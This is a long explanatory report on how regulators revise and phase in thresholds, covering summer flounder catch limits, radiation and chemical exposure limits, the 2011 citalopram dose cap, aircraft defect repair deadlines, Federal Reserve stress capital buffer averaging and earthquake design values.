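In a form letter, 841 people asked the government to wait for a full new assessment, which they expected in early 2017. Nobody had scheduled one for flounder, and the government suggested they were thinking of the black sea bass assessment. The full flounder assessment came at the end of 2018.

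### Why the limit nearly doubled in 2019

The new assessment supported an ABC of 25.03 million pounds a year for 2019 to 2021, 89% more than in 2018, mainly because the records of anglers' catch had been corrected. The federal survey of anglers had replaced telephone calls with mailed questionnaires and changed its interviews at fishing sites. *Review of Summer Flounder Specifications for 2021* (Dancy, 2020) reports that the revision raised the recreational catch for 1981 to 2017 by an average of 30%.

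A larger past catch justified a larger future one because the estimated fishing rate hardly changed. The ages of fish in the surveys show how quickly each generation dies off, independently of the catch records. Suppose the ages indicate that people catch a quarter of the stock each year. A catch of 10,000 tonnes would then imply a stock of 40,000 tonnes, and a catch of 13,000 tonnes would imply a stock of 52,000.

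The fish were also growing more slowly and maturing later, which affected the reference points. The target for the spawning stock fell from roughly 62,500 to 57,200 tonnes, so a stock of the same size now looked healthier. The committee found no major retrospective pattern in the new model.

The increase in the ABC allowed less additional fishing than its size suggests. The recreational harvest limit rose by 74%, from 4.42 to 7.69 million pounds, but the new survey also counted more fish for the same amount of angling. In 2019 anglers used all of their larger limit. The commercial quota also rose by 74%, and this was a real increase because dealers weigh commercial landings.

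The 2017 cut was larger than necessary to end overfishing, but continuing the phase-in would probably have been a mistake even by the new, more favourable assessment. That assessment put the 2017 fishing rate at 0.334, 25% below the overfishing threshold of 0.448. Managers could have allowed about a third more catch that year without exceeding the threshold, although this would have used up the entire margin. If they had kept the 15.86 million pounds in the phase-in plan and catches had risen in proportion, the rate would have been about 0.47, slightly above the threshold.

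Commercial fishers have a stronger complaint. They were supposed to get 60% of landings, but anglers had been catching more than the records showed, so the commercial fishers' true share was smaller. With accurate records, their 2017 quota could have been larger for the same total amount of fishing.

The council set a constant limit for 2019 to 2021 by averaging three yearly values. This again meant more risk at first and less later, but the chance of overfishing fell only from 37% to 34%. Council staff later recommended raising the 2021 limit by 8%, solely because the council had decided to accept more risk.

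### When the estimate is still too high

If the estimate behind a phase-in is too high, the excess catch is larger and lasts longer than anyone agreed to. This happened with both stocks. After the large correction of 1989, scientists still overestimated the safe catch of cod. The flounder forecast for 2017 fell by 15% within a year.

| | Northern cod, 1989 | Summer flounder, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut that the assessment called for | 53% | about 45% |
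| Cut in the first year | 12% | 29% |
| First-year limit compared with making the whole cut | 88% higher | about 29% higher |
| Time until managers abandoned gradual cuts | about three and a half years | one year |

The flounder managers made a much larger first cut and scheduled an update for the next summer. US law also prevented the council from exceeding its scientists' recommendation, whereas the Canadian minister could set a limit far above the catch the policy implied. These differences probably limited the damage, but the flounder managers may also have been luckier. They did not know in 2016 that the catch records were wrong, or that correcting them would make the stock look larger.

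Before phasing in a cut, managers should check whether recent revisions all went in the same direction. If so, scientists should first correct the estimate or widen the margin, even if that makes the cut larger. The flounder assessment already showed this kind of one-directional revision, called a retrospective pattern, when the council asked for a phase-in, so the warning was available in time.

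Two cases cannot show how often phase-ins fail. Northern cod is well documented because its collapse led to official inquiries, and a phase-in that worked would have attracted much less attention. There is no second northern cod stock for which managers made the full cut at once, so the argument about natural deaths remains unsettled. Researchers could run a better test by collecting every assessment that called for a cut of, say, 30% or more and comparing what happened to the stocks with and without a phase-in. They would have to allow for each stock's initial condition, because managers are more likely to delay a cut when they think the fish can withstand it.

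## Revising exposure limits for radiation, chemicals and medicines

The managers of northern cod and summer flounder spread their cuts over several years by lowering the catch limit in steps. Regulators who limit people's exposure to radiation, chemicals or medicines usually publish the new limit in a single step and decide separately when people must comply. Their revisions can also be far larger, as in 2023, when European scientists lowered the tolerable intake of one chemical by a factor of 20,000.

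### Radiation limits for workers

Regulators measure radiation doses in millisieverts, a unit that accounts for the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. For cancer, they assume that the extra risk is proportional to the dose, however small. Under this assumption, no limit above zero is completely safe, so regulators have to decide how much risk to accept. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set its 1991 limit so that workers' risk of dying from a cancer caused by radiation at work roughly matched the risk of death in industries without radiation.

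Much of the evidence on radiation risk comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In the 1980s, scientists re-estimated the doses those survivors had received. Such a correction changes the risk estimate even if nobody else falls ill. Suppose scientists had linked 100 extra cancers to an estimated total dose of 2,000 units. If the true total was 1,000, each unit did twice as much harm as they had thought.

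In 1990 the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent expert body, cut its recommended limit for workers from 50 mSv a year to an average of 20 mSv a year over five years. A worker could still receive 50 mSv in a single year, but the total allowed over five years fell from 250 to 100 mSv.

The ICRP can only recommend limits. The European Union wrote this one into law in 1996 and gave its members until 2000 to apply it. The United States kept its limit at 50 mSv. The NRC was revising its own rules when the ICRP made its recommendation, but declined to follow it, citing its own regulatory experience. In 2012 the agency's commissioners rejected a staff proposal to prepare the case for a lower limit. A wider revision of the rules continued until 2016, when the agency dropped it. Most commenters had opposed the revision, largely because they doubted that the safety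 benefits justified the cost. In 2021 the agency also rejected petitions to raise the limit to 100 mSv.

American and European workers have had different radiation limits for decades, although their regulators rely on much the same evidence. The regulators disagree mainly about how much protection is worth paying for, so another study of atomic bomb survivors would not settle the matter.

### The lens of the eye

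Radiation can also cloud the lens of the eye. Regulators have traditionally assumed that this happens only above some threshold dose, which let them set a limit below it. In 2011 the ICRP lowered its estimate of the threshold to 0.5 gray, equivalent to 500 mSv of X-rays or gamma rays, and cut its limit for the lens from 150 mSv a year to an average of 20. The European Union adopted the new limit in 2013 and gave its members until 2018 to comply. In the United States, a scientific advisory council recommended an annual limit of 50 mSv in 2016.

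The NRC still allows 150 mSv a year. It calls the evidence preliminary and notes that this limit is less than half the new threshold of 500 mSv. That comparison is reassuring only if the lens recovers between years. If the damage accumulates, a worker who received the maximum every year would reach the threshold in a little over three years under the US limit, in ten years under the advisory council's and in 25 under the ICRP's.

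### The 2026 review of US radiation rules

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider its assumption that every dose carries some risk, and to consider fixed limits. The order also criticised the ALARA principle, which requires employers to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when they are below the limit. The NRC published its proposal on 15 July 2026 and took comments until 31 August, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026) reports that the new rule could take effect early in 2027.

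The NRC proposes to keep its dose limits and its model in which risk is proportional to dose, because it found no scientific consensus on a dose below which radiation cannot cause cancer. It cites a 2020 analysis that concluded any such dose would be no higher than 10 mSv. A limit based on a safe threshold might therefore need to be far lower than the current 50 mSv limit for workers.

Employers would no longer have to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Instead, they would have to add protective measures as doses passed set levels below the limit. Some workers could also exceed the annual limit if their total dose over several years stayed within bounds.

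Ho Nieh, the NRC's chairman, compares ALARA to a rule that tells drivers to go as slowly as reasonably achievable on a road that already has a speed limit. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a watchdog group, told Texas Public Radio that dropping ALARA would remove companies' incentive to keep up practices that protect people. According to KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, the NRC expects doses to stay far below the limits anyway, partly because work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive.

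The NRC estimates that the whole proposal would save the industry about $9.5 million a year, excluding benefits it could not quantify, and Nieh expects the main gain to be faster design of new reactors. Existing plants will save little if they keep their current practices. Large savings would probably mean that they had cut back on protection, which could raise doses. Comparing workers' doses before and after the change would show whether plants had cut back, but the proposal would also reduce what employers have to report about those doses.

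The 2026 proposal would keep the basic limit for workers at 50 mSv but weaken their protection by dropping ALARA, the requirement to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Because employers have had to keep doses well below 50 mSv, the gap between the American and European limits has mattered less than it seemed. It would matter more if employers could let doses rise.

### Bisphenol A and the choice of endpoint

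Manufacturers use bisphenol A (BPA) in hard plastics and food can coatings, and small amounts get into food. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) sets a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2015 it set a temporary value of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight because the evidence was uncertain, according to EFSA's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk*. In April 2023 it lowered the value to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram. For a 70 kg adult, the tolerable amount fell from 280 micrograms a day to 0.014 micrograms.

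Most of the change came from a new endpoint, the health effect on which scientists base a limit. In 2015 EFSA used changes in mouse kidney weight, and in 2023 it used an increase in the share of T helper cells, a type of immune cell, in mouse spleens. According to Vakblad Voedingsindustrie's *EFSA finds harmful health effects of bisphenol A in food*, EFSA's experts thought this increase could lead to allergic lung inflammation and autoimmune disease. For each endpoint, they converted the dose in mice to an equivalent human dose and divided it by an uncertainty factor, which serves as the margin.

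| | 2015 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent human dose (nanograms per kg per day) | 609,000 | 8.2 | 74,000 times lower |
| Uncertainty factor | 150 | 50 | 3 times smaller |
| Tolerable intake after rounding (nanograms per kg per day) | 4,000 | 0.2 | 20,000 times lower |

The margin narrowed because EFSA had filled most of the gaps in the evidence. With the old factor of 150, the tolerable intake would have been about a third as high.

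Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) rejected the new value. It saw no evidence that the extra immune cells had harmed the mice, and doubted that the finding mattered for people, according to BeverageDaily's *Bisphenol A in food is a health risk* (2023). BfR based its own value on effects on sperm and described the uncertainties with probability distributions instead of a series of fixed factors. It arrived at 200 nanograms per kilogram, one-twentieth of the old value but 1,000 times EFSA's.

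The choice between these values determines whether intake in Europe counts as a widespread health problem. EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* estimates that people take in 100 to 1,000 times the new tolerable amount, or about 20 to 200 nanograms per kilogram a day. This far exceeds EFSA's limit but is within BfR's. The intake estimates date from 2015, and intake may have fallen since then.

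BfR's objection is serious because a change in a cell count is not itself an illness. But a regulator who waits for illness may act too late, and an early sign can be a good basis for a limit if it reliably predicts disease. Following exposed animals for longer would provide the most useful new evidence, by showing whether those with more of these cells develop allergies or autoimmune disease at similar doses.

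EFSA's method also tends towards strictness because it examines many possible effects and bases the limit on the one that appears at the lowest dose. The lowest of several uncertain estimates will, on average, be too low, which is the optimizer's curse in reverse. Limits should still protect people against the most sensitive effect, but applying a fixed uncertainty factor to the lowest estimate can add more caution than anyone intended. EFSA's 2021 draft had proposed an even lower value of 0.04 nanograms, a fifth of the final figure, according to Food Packaging Forum.

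The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also disagreed with EFSA. According to the UK's Committee on Toxicity, European bodies that cannot resolve such a dispute must give the European Commission a joint document setting it out. EFSA and EMA (2023) attribute their dispute mainly to differences in scientific approach. Publishing the disagreement lets outsiders see which judgements matter, but someone still has to choose between the two positions.

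The European Union banned BPA in materials that touch food. The ban became law in January 2025 and gave manufacturers of most products 18 months to comply. Manufacturers of some cans, including those for fish, fruit and vegetables, have until January 2028, nearly five years after EFSA published its new value.

### PFOA in drinking water

PFOA is an industrial chemical that breaks down extremely slowly and has contaminated drinking water in many places. In 2016 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) advised that drinking water should contain no more than 70 parts per trillion of PFOA. In 2022 an interim advisory lowered this to 0.004 parts per trillion, 17,500 times less. In 2024 the EPA set an enforceable limit of 4 parts per trillion.

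These three numbers represent different things, so they do not by themselves show that the EPA overreacted in 2022 and then loosened its advice a thousandfold. The 2022 figure was an estimate of how much PFOA a person could safely drink over a lifetime. Laboratories could not reliably measure PFOA below about 4 parts per trillion, so a water company could not have shown that it met the advisory. A sample with no measurable PFOA might have contained several hundred times the advised amount.

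US drinking water law uses two numbers for a contaminant. The first is a health goal, which ignores cost and technology. The EPA set this goal at zero for PFOA because it judged the chemical likely to cause cancer. The second is an enforceable limit, which must be as close to the goal as is feasible. For PFOA the limit is 4 parts per trillion, the lowest level the EPA thought it could enforce, so water with 3 parts per trillion may still carry some risk. If laboratories learn to measure smaller amounts, the EPA could tighten the limit without any new evidence of harm.

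Publishing both an enforceable limit and a health goal is better than publishing either alone, provided that the agency explains the gap between them. A limit alone would hide the remaining risk, and a goal alone would give water companies a target that nobody could check. Residents also need to know how much risk remains at 4 parts per trillion, since "above zero" could mean a serious danger or a negligible one.

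The 2024 rule gave water companies until 2029 to meet the limit, because they need time to test their supplies and build treatment plants. In 2025 the EPA said it intended to extend the deadline to 2031. The limit would stay the same, but a town whose water exceeds it, at 20 parts per trillion for example, could wait two more years for cleaner water.

### The 2011 dose cap for citalopram

On 24 August 2011, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lowered the maximum daily dose of citalopram, a widely used antidepressant, from 60 mg to 40 mg because the drug can lengthen the QT interval, part of the heart's electrical cycle. A long QT interval can lead to torsade de pointes, a rare and sometimes fatal abnormal rhythm.

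The main evidence for capping citalopram at 40 mg a day was a randomised trial in which 119 people took the drug and a placebo at different times. According to the FDA's *Abnormal heart rhythms associated with high doses of Celexa* (2011), citalopram lengthened the QT interval by 8.5 milliseconds at 20 mg a day and 18.5 milliseconds at 60 mg, and the FDA estimated the effect of 40 mg at 12.6 milliseconds. *Cardiac Safety Concerns Remain for Citalopram at Dosages Above 40 mg/Day*, a letter defending the cap, puts the increase at which the risk of torsade de pointes can rise at about 15 milliseconds.

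Trials had also found that 60 mg worked no better than 40 mg. If the higher dose has no added benefit, patients lose nothing from a lower cap, and even a tiny risk justifies it. This reasoning works well for new patients but overlooks people who already take a high dose and may be harmed by the change itself.

The FDA told patients not to change their dose without talking to a doctor, and warned that stopping suddenly could cause side effects. But the new maximum applied immediately, with no schedule for reducing existing doses. The health service for US veterans issued its own bulletin within weeks. It asked doctors to reduce high doses where possible but allowed exceptions after they completed eight listed steps, according to Rosenheck's editorial *Risk Management and Unintended Consequences* (2016).

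Prescribing changed slowly even after an immediate cap on citalopram doses. Within 180 days, 60% of veterans on more than 40 mg had moved to a lower dose. *Assessing Responsiveness of Health Systems to Drug Safety Warnings* found that high-dose use fell by only about 2% a month. After a second warning in 2012, 31% of older patients were still taking more than the 20 mg recommended for their age. In German-speaking countries, the share of citalopram patients above the new limits fell from 16% in 2005–2010 to 5% in 2012–2017, according to *Dear Doctor Letters regarding citalopram and escitalopram*.

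### What happened to veterans whose doses fell

Researchers at the veterans' health service followed 35,848 patients who were taking more than 40 mg (64 mg on average) when the warning came out. Over the next year, doctors reduced the dose for 18,407 of them. The researchers compared how often patients died or went into hospital before and after a reduction, adjusting for 109 characteristics. The last column gives the hazard ratio, which is the adjusted rate after a reduction divided by the adjusted rate before it.

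| Events per 100 patient-years | Dose still above 40 mg | Dose reduced | Adjusted hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or any hospital stay | 10.6 | 27.3 | 4.5 |
| Death or hospital stay for depression or self-injury | 2.6 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Death or hospital stay for abnormal heart rhythm or fainting | 2.1 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| Death | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Patients were not assigned to dose reductions at random, so the apparent finding that the cap put many of them in hospital and saved no lives may be wrong. The pattern of hospital stays also casts doubt on it. Mental health disorders accounted for 20% of stays after a reduction and 14% of those without one. The rate of mental-health stays was therefore about 3.7 times as high after a reduction, but the rate of other stays was also about 2.4 times as high. A lower dose of an antidepressant is unlikely to have more than doubled hospital stays for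 unrelated illnesses.

More likely, patients who are becoming ill see doctors more often, and those doctors then notice the high dose and reduce it. The researchers could not adjust for this, because all 109 characteristics came from the year before August 2011. If the same bias affected every kind of hospital stay equally, the dose reduction itself would explain only about a 1.5-fold increase in mental-health stays. This rough calculation suggests that the harm was real but much smaller than the headline figure of 4.5.

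Krijnsen, van Os and Wunderink (2017), in *Citalopram Discontinuation More Harmful Than Gradual Dosage Reduction?*, asked whether patients who had stopped the drug altogether accounted for some of the harm. The researchers replied that they had stopped counting a patient's events after a 30-day gap in prescriptions. They had assigned any events before that to the high-dose group, which would make reductions look safer than they were. Allowing a 90-day gap gave similar results. Krijnsen and colleagues also pointed out that patients especially vulnerable to high doses might have died before the study began, which would make high doses look safer than they are for a new patient.

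Why patients got worse also matters. Rosenheck thinks withdrawal from a high dose is a more likely cause than too little medicine afterwards. Withdrawal would do harm only once, and doctors could probably reduce that harm by lowering the dose more slowly. But if 40 mg was too little for some patients, a slower reduction would only postpone the harm. The study did not compare fast and slow reductions, so it is weak evidence that the speed of the change did the damage.

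### Whether the citalopram cap prevented deaths

Rosenheck also argues that later research undermined the reason for the cap. In *Evaluation of the FDA warning against prescribing citalopram*, Zivin and colleagues (2013) studied 618,450 veterans who had taken the drug and found that the risk of dangerous heart rhythms or death was no higher at doses above 40 mg, and appeared to be lower.

The letter defending the cap gives good reasons to doubt this result. Doctors tended to prescribe lower doses to older and sicker patients, which would make high doses look safe. High doses of sertraline, an antidepressant with no such warning, looked protective too. Torsade is so rare that a database study would probably not detect it. Even if high doses killed one patient in 12,000, that would be only about 10 of the 2,519 deaths in the high-dose group. Eight similar studies had failed to detect the danger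 of two other drugs that regulators removed from the US market because they clearly caused torsade.

*Risk of Ventricular Arrhythmia with Citalopram and Escitalopram* found that 0.06% of older adults in Ontario who started citalopram went to hospital with a dangerous heart rhythm within 90 days, compared with 0.04% of those who started either of two other antidepressants. This supports the concern about citalopram but does not show how much riskier a 60 mg dose is than a 40 mg dose.

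If the risk was one death in 12,000, reducing the dose for 18,407 veterans would have prevented one or two deaths. If the dose reductions caused a 1.5-fold increase in mental-health stays, they led to roughly 140 extra stays. Some people would accept that exchange and others would not, but the decision is much closer than the FDA implied by arguing that the higher dose had no benefit.

The FDA could have avoided much of this difficulty by applying the cap at once to new patients and asking doctors to lower existing doses gradually, with heart monitoring in the meantime. In March 2012, the agency's *Revised recommendations for Celexa* kept the 40 mg maximum but stopped ruling out the drug completely for people born with a long QT interval, because some of them might have no good alternative.

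### Changing the number before the duty to comply

In most of these cases, people learned the new number years before anyone had to comply with it.

| Threshold | Factor by which it tightened | Time from new number to duty to comply |
|---|---|---|
| Radiation dose for workers, EU | 2.5 | About 10 years |
| Radiation dose to the lens, EU | 7.5 | About 7 years |
| Bisphenol A, EU | 20,000 | 3 to 5 years |
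| PFOA in drinking water, US, 2016 to 2024 | 17.5 | 5 years, or 7 with the planned extension |
| Citalopram, US | 1.5 | None |

The time allowed for a revision depends more on what people have to change, such as a treatment plant, a can coating or a prescription, than on the size of the revision, which matters little. The smallest revision took effect fastest, but patients' bodies had to adjust to it, and the FDA set aside no time for this. As with fishing fleets, the burden of adjusting can justify a delay even when the new number is right.

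Setting the final limit at once, with a later deadline for meeting it, informs residents better than lowering the limit in steps. A family that learns its water contains five times the new limit can buy a filter while the supplier builds a treatment plant. Residents can also see how long their water will remain above the limit, and can object if the agency moves the deadline. If the EPA had lowered the limit from 70 to 4 in yearly steps, that family's water would have counted as acceptable for most of the transition.

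A strict limit can give a false impression of protection, because a regulator under pressure can keep the limit and extend the deadline for meeting it, which attracts less attention than loosening the limit. Reporting each year how many people are still exposed above the new limit would show the effect of these extensions.

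## Time allowed to comply: aircraft defects, bank capital and earthquake maps

American water companies got years to meet the PFOA limit because treatment plants take years to build. Aviation regulators instead base the deadline for a repair on how much extra risk they will allow an aircraft to carry before it is repaired.

### A risk budget for aircraft defects

When an aircraft part turns out to fail more often than its designers assumed, the regulator can issue an airworthiness directive, a legal order that states the repair and the time allowed for it. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, publishes guidance on how much time a directive may allow.

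The guidance starts from a target for large airliners of no more than one fatal accident from technical causes per ten million flying hours. For an aircraft that flies 60,000 hours in its life, this amounts to a 0.6% chance of such an accident. EASA assigns three-quarters of that risk to the basic design and keeps the remaining quarter, 0.15%, for defects that come to light later. It assumes that an aircraft might have ten of these in its life, so each defect gets a budget of 0.015%, or 1.5 in 10,000. The time allowed is then

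flying hours = 0.00015 / extra chance of a catastrophe per flying hour

| Extra chance of a catastrophe per flying hour | Flying hours allowed | Time allowed at 3,000 hours a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25 million | 3,750 | 15 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 1,500 | 6 months |
| 1 in 2 million | 300 | 6 weeks |
| 1 in 1 million | 150 | 3 weeks |
| 1 in 500,000 | 75 | 9 days |

If the extra risk is above 1 in 500,000 per hour, EASA regards grounding as the only option, except perhaps for specially authorised flights that bring empty aircraft back to base. The formula alone would let an aircraft with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per hour fly for another 15 hours. That would hardly change the aircraft's lifetime risk, but the passengers on those flights would face 100 times the target risk. At the cut-off, the defect is already about twice as dangerous as all other causes of fatal accidents combined.

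Suppose engineers find that a faulty valve adds a risk of 1 in 2 million per hour. Airlines would have six weeks to replace it. If regular inspections would catch four out of five failing valves in time, the remaining risk would be 1 in 10 million per hour, and the airlines would have six months. EASA tells regulators to look for such temporary measures before they calculate the deadline.

The guidance also stops airlines from understating a risk by averaging it across a fleet. If 10 aircraft in a fleet of 100 have valves from a bad batch, and each of the 10 carries an extra risk of 1 in 1 million, the fleet average is only 1 in 10 million. Using that average would allow six months for a repair that should be done within three weeks. EASA permits averaging only when nobody knows which aircraft have the bad valves.

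A further limit requires the chance of a catastrophe among all the affected aircraft to stay below 10% during the repairs. If 100 aircraft each use their full budget, the chance is 1.5%, so this limit matters only for fleets of more than about 670. With 2,000 aircraft and an extra risk of 1 in 10 million, it cuts the average time allowed from six months to two. A 10% chance of a crash is still high, and EASA says airlines should not use the full time if they can make the repair sooner without great expense or disruption.

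The formula leaves out the cost of the repair, so a difficult repair gets no more time than an easy one. EASA lets regulators weigh costs, but only among options that stay within the risk limits. The cost model for phase-ins has no such limit, so it would allow a long delay if adjustment were expensive enough. A change cap sets the pace regardless of the danger.

### Uncertainty about the failure rate

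A budget is only as reliable as the estimate of the failure rate. The total risk is proportional to that rate, so regulators should use the mean of the posterior, which can be well above the median. If the posterior is lognormal with a median of 1 in 10 million and a σ of 1, the mean is 1.65 times the median, and the time allowed should be about 910 flying hours instead of 1,500. EASA asks for "reasonably cautious assumptions", which would also tend to shorten the time allowed, but it lets engineers decide how cautious to be.

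The United States has its own method for large aircraft, the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA)'s *TARAM Handbook* explains how to calculate the risk from a defect and gives guidelines for judging it. Staff use the result to recommend whether a review board should call the defect unsafe, and to choose when to repair it. The calculation is one of several factors in the decision, according to a draft FAA policy statement.

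The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) found that the FAA gave its staff no explicit guidance on how uncertainty in the calculated risk should affect the decision. The omission matters most for new problems, when few failures have occurred. One failure in 10 million hours and 50 failures in 500 million hours both give an estimated rate of 1 in 10 million, but the 95% upper limit is nearly five times the estimate in the first case and only about 1.3 times in the second. A regulator who looks only at the estimate would give both defects the same deadline.

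### Why bank capital requirements swing

The US Federal Reserve has had trouble with a threshold that moves too much. Every year it runs a stress test, which estimates how much capital each large bank would lose in a severe imaginary recession. Capital is mostly shareholders' money, which absorbs losses before depositors lose anything, and regulators measure it as a percentage of the bank's assets, weighted by risk. The result determines the stress capital buffer, which the bank must hold on top of a fixed minimum:

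buffer = largest projected fall in the capital ratio + one year's planned dividends

The minimum buffer is 2.5%. From 2020 to 2024 the buffer averaged 3.88%, and the average bank's buffer changed by 0.65 percentage points a year, according to the Federal Reserve's *Modifications to the Capital Plan Rule and Stress Capital Buffer Requirement*. For a bank with $1 trillion in risk-weighted assets, a change of that size is $6.5 billion of capital. The projected fall for all tested banks together shrank from 2.8 percentage points in 2024 to 1.8 in 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

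Some of these swings reflect real changes in the banks' loans and investments. But the Federal Reserve also writes a new recession scenario every year and improves its models, and the state of the economy at the start of the test changes, so a bank could face a higher requirement without changing its business.

A sudden increase in a bank's capital requirement can be expensive, because the bank may have to sell new shares at a bad time or cut back its lending. Many banks hold more capital than required to avoid this, and the Federal Reserve expects them to hold less of this extra capital if the requirement becomes more predictable. That would free money for lending, but banks could end up with less capital even if the requirement stayed the same on average.

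### The proposal to average two years

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed to base the buffer on the average of the two latest tests. In its example, a bank's projected fall is 3.5 percentage points one year and 5.5 the next, and its dividends add 1.5, so the buffer would be 6% instead of 7%. Banks would also get three more months before a new buffer took effect. The table compares this proposal with the existing rule and two alternatives, using past test results.

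| | Average buffer | Average yearly change (percentage points) | Average age of the data when the buffer takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest test only | 3.88% | 0.65 | 11 months |
| Two-year average, three-month delay | 3.82% | 0.54 | 18 months |
| Three-year average, no delay | 3.74% | 0.39 | 21 months |
| Two-year average for increases only, three-month delay | 3.73% | 0.54 | 18 months |

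Bank associations asked for averaging that would soften increases, according to the Financial Services Forum's *Financial Associations Recommend Key Changes to Federal Reserve Stress Capital Buffer Proposal*. They argue that raising capital quickly costs much more than reducing it. But averaging only the increases lowers the requirement on average. Suppose a bank's true need is always 4%, and each test is equally likely to give 3% or 5%. A rise from 3% to 5% would count as 4%, but a fall to 3% would count in full, so the requirement would average 3.75%. The Federal Reserve's figures show a similar loss of capital, with no gain in stability over ordinary averaging.

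### A one-off error and a lasting change

The next table shows the effect of two-year averaging when a test result jumps from 4% to 6%. On the left, the jump is an error that affects one test, and on the right, it occurs because the bank has become permanently riskier.

| Year | Test result, one-off error | Requirement | Test result, lasting change | Requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
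| 2 | 6% | 5% | 6% | 5% |
| 3 | 4% | 5% | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 4% | 4% | 6% | 6% |

Averaging the two latest tests halves the error but makes it last twice as long. This helps if one large mistake does more harm than two small ones, as it probably does when a bank has to raise money quickly. After a lasting rise in risk, the bank has one percentage point too little capital for a year. If its risk keeps growing, the requirement never catches up. When the capital it truly needs rises by half a point every year, the average is always a quarter of a point too low.

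The amount by which averaging reduces the buffer's yearly changes also helps show whether those changes were temporary or permanent. If test results varied at random around a fixed level, averaging two of them would halve the typical yearly change. If every change were permanent and unpredictable, averaging would reduce it by only about 29%. For the eight US banks that regulators class as systemically important worldwide, the reduction was about 44%, which suggests that much of the movement was temporary. For the next tier of large banks it was only 13%, perhaps because successive changes tended to be in the same direction. Dividends, which the proposal does not average, may explain some of the difference, and five years of data are too few to be sure.

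Averaging does not correct an error that recurs every year. The Levy Economics Institute's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (2026) argues that the stress tests have such an error, because they count banks' income from high interest rates but miss much of the loss in value of their older, fixed-rate assets. The projected fall in capital shrank to 1.6 percentage points in 2026, mainly because projected revenues were higher. The average of the 2025 and 2026 results is 1.7, so averaging makes the requirement slightly stricter while results are falling. But if later tests begin to capture the missing losses, averaging will delay the increase in the requirement just when banks need more capital.

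The Federal Reserve did avoid smoothing the same change twice. It proposed to drop its existing policy of phasing in major model changes over two years, because averaging would also spread out their effect. If it had kept both, a new model would have had a quarter of its effect in the first year, three-quarters by the second and all of it by the third.

### Where the bank rule stands

The Federal Reserve voted 6 to 1 on 30 September 2026 to adopt averaging (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). Averaging will begin in 2028, so that the public will have commented on the models used in both tests. Under a companion rule, the Fed will invite comments every year on the scenarios and on major model changes. It expects the two rules together to cut yearly swings by about half without much effect on total capital (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações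 para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*, in Portuguese). Governor Michael Barr, who cast the dissenting vote, said the changes would significantly weaken the test and leave it without credibility.

The Federal Reserve's *Large Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) confirms that banks will keep their 2025 buffers until 2027. Barr (2026) opposed this freeze too, objecting in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* to holding buffers at "outdated levels" when the 2026 test would show the banks' latest risks. The balance sheets behind the frozen buffers will be roughly three years old when new buffers replace them, a much longer lag than averaging causes.

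The 2026 test was slightly milder than the 2025 one, so the freeze probably left requirements a little too strict on average. The Federal Reserve could not have known this when it voted in February, four months before the results. An individual bank whose risks had grown would still have avoided an increase.

### Why earthquake design values go up and down

US building codes have had a similar problem with earthquake design values, which set how much shaking a new building must withstand. The values come from national hazard models that the US Geological Survey revises every few years, so a site's value can fall in one edition and rise again in the next, even though the real hazard has barely changed.

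The models combine estimates of where faults lie, how often they slip and how shaking weakens with distance. Instruments have recorded few very large earthquakes at close range, so new data or a new method can shift the results noticeably. In 2010 the national standard for structural loads, ASCE 7, also changed the basis for design values at most sites from a fixed chance of strong shaking to a fixed chance that a building would collapse, 1% in 50 years. This changed design values even where the hazard estimate stayed the same.

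Small changes in design values can have large effects because the codes sort buildings into categories. For an ordinary building, a short-period design value of 0.50 g (half the acceleration due to gravity) can put it in a stricter category than 0.49 g would, with different construction rules. A 2% revision may therefore require an engineer to redesign a building, even though the value is uncertain by far more than 2%.

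Project 17, a committee of engineers and scientists that planned a new generation of the maps, looked for ways to stop this. It considered a form of dead band, in which the old value would stay unless the new one differed by more than the uncertainty. The next edition of ASCE 7, in 2022, still moved to values from a newer hazard model.

A change in a design value can be well established even when the value itself is uncertain. Suppose the shaking at a site is uncertain by 30%, mainly because scientists disagree about how shaking weakens with distance. Geologists then show that a nearby fault slips more often than anyone thought, which raises the design value by 10% whichever side is right. The committee should accept the 10% increase, even though it is much smaller than the 30% uncertainty. It should compare a change with the uncertainty about the change itself, excluding errors that the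 old and new values share.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the calculated design value rises by 10% in each of three editions, the total increase is 33%. With a 30% band, comparing each calculation with the previous one would never trigger a change, but comparing it with the value in force would trigger one at the third edition.

By then builders would have put up many buildings to the old value. A bank can correct a shortage of capital within a year or two, but a building's strength usually stays the same for decades. This is a reason to use a narrow band for earthquake values, at least when the new value is stricter.

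### Choosing between a budget, averaging and a dead band

Each of these methods deals with a different error, and each lets others through.

| Method | Guards against | Does not guard against |
|---|---|---|
| Risk budget | Leaving people exposed to a known danger for too long | A wrong estimate of the danger |
| Averaging | One unusual result | An error that recurs in every estimate, or a slow response to real deterioration |
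| Ignoring small changes | Frequent revisions that only reflect noise | A real change that stays inside the band |

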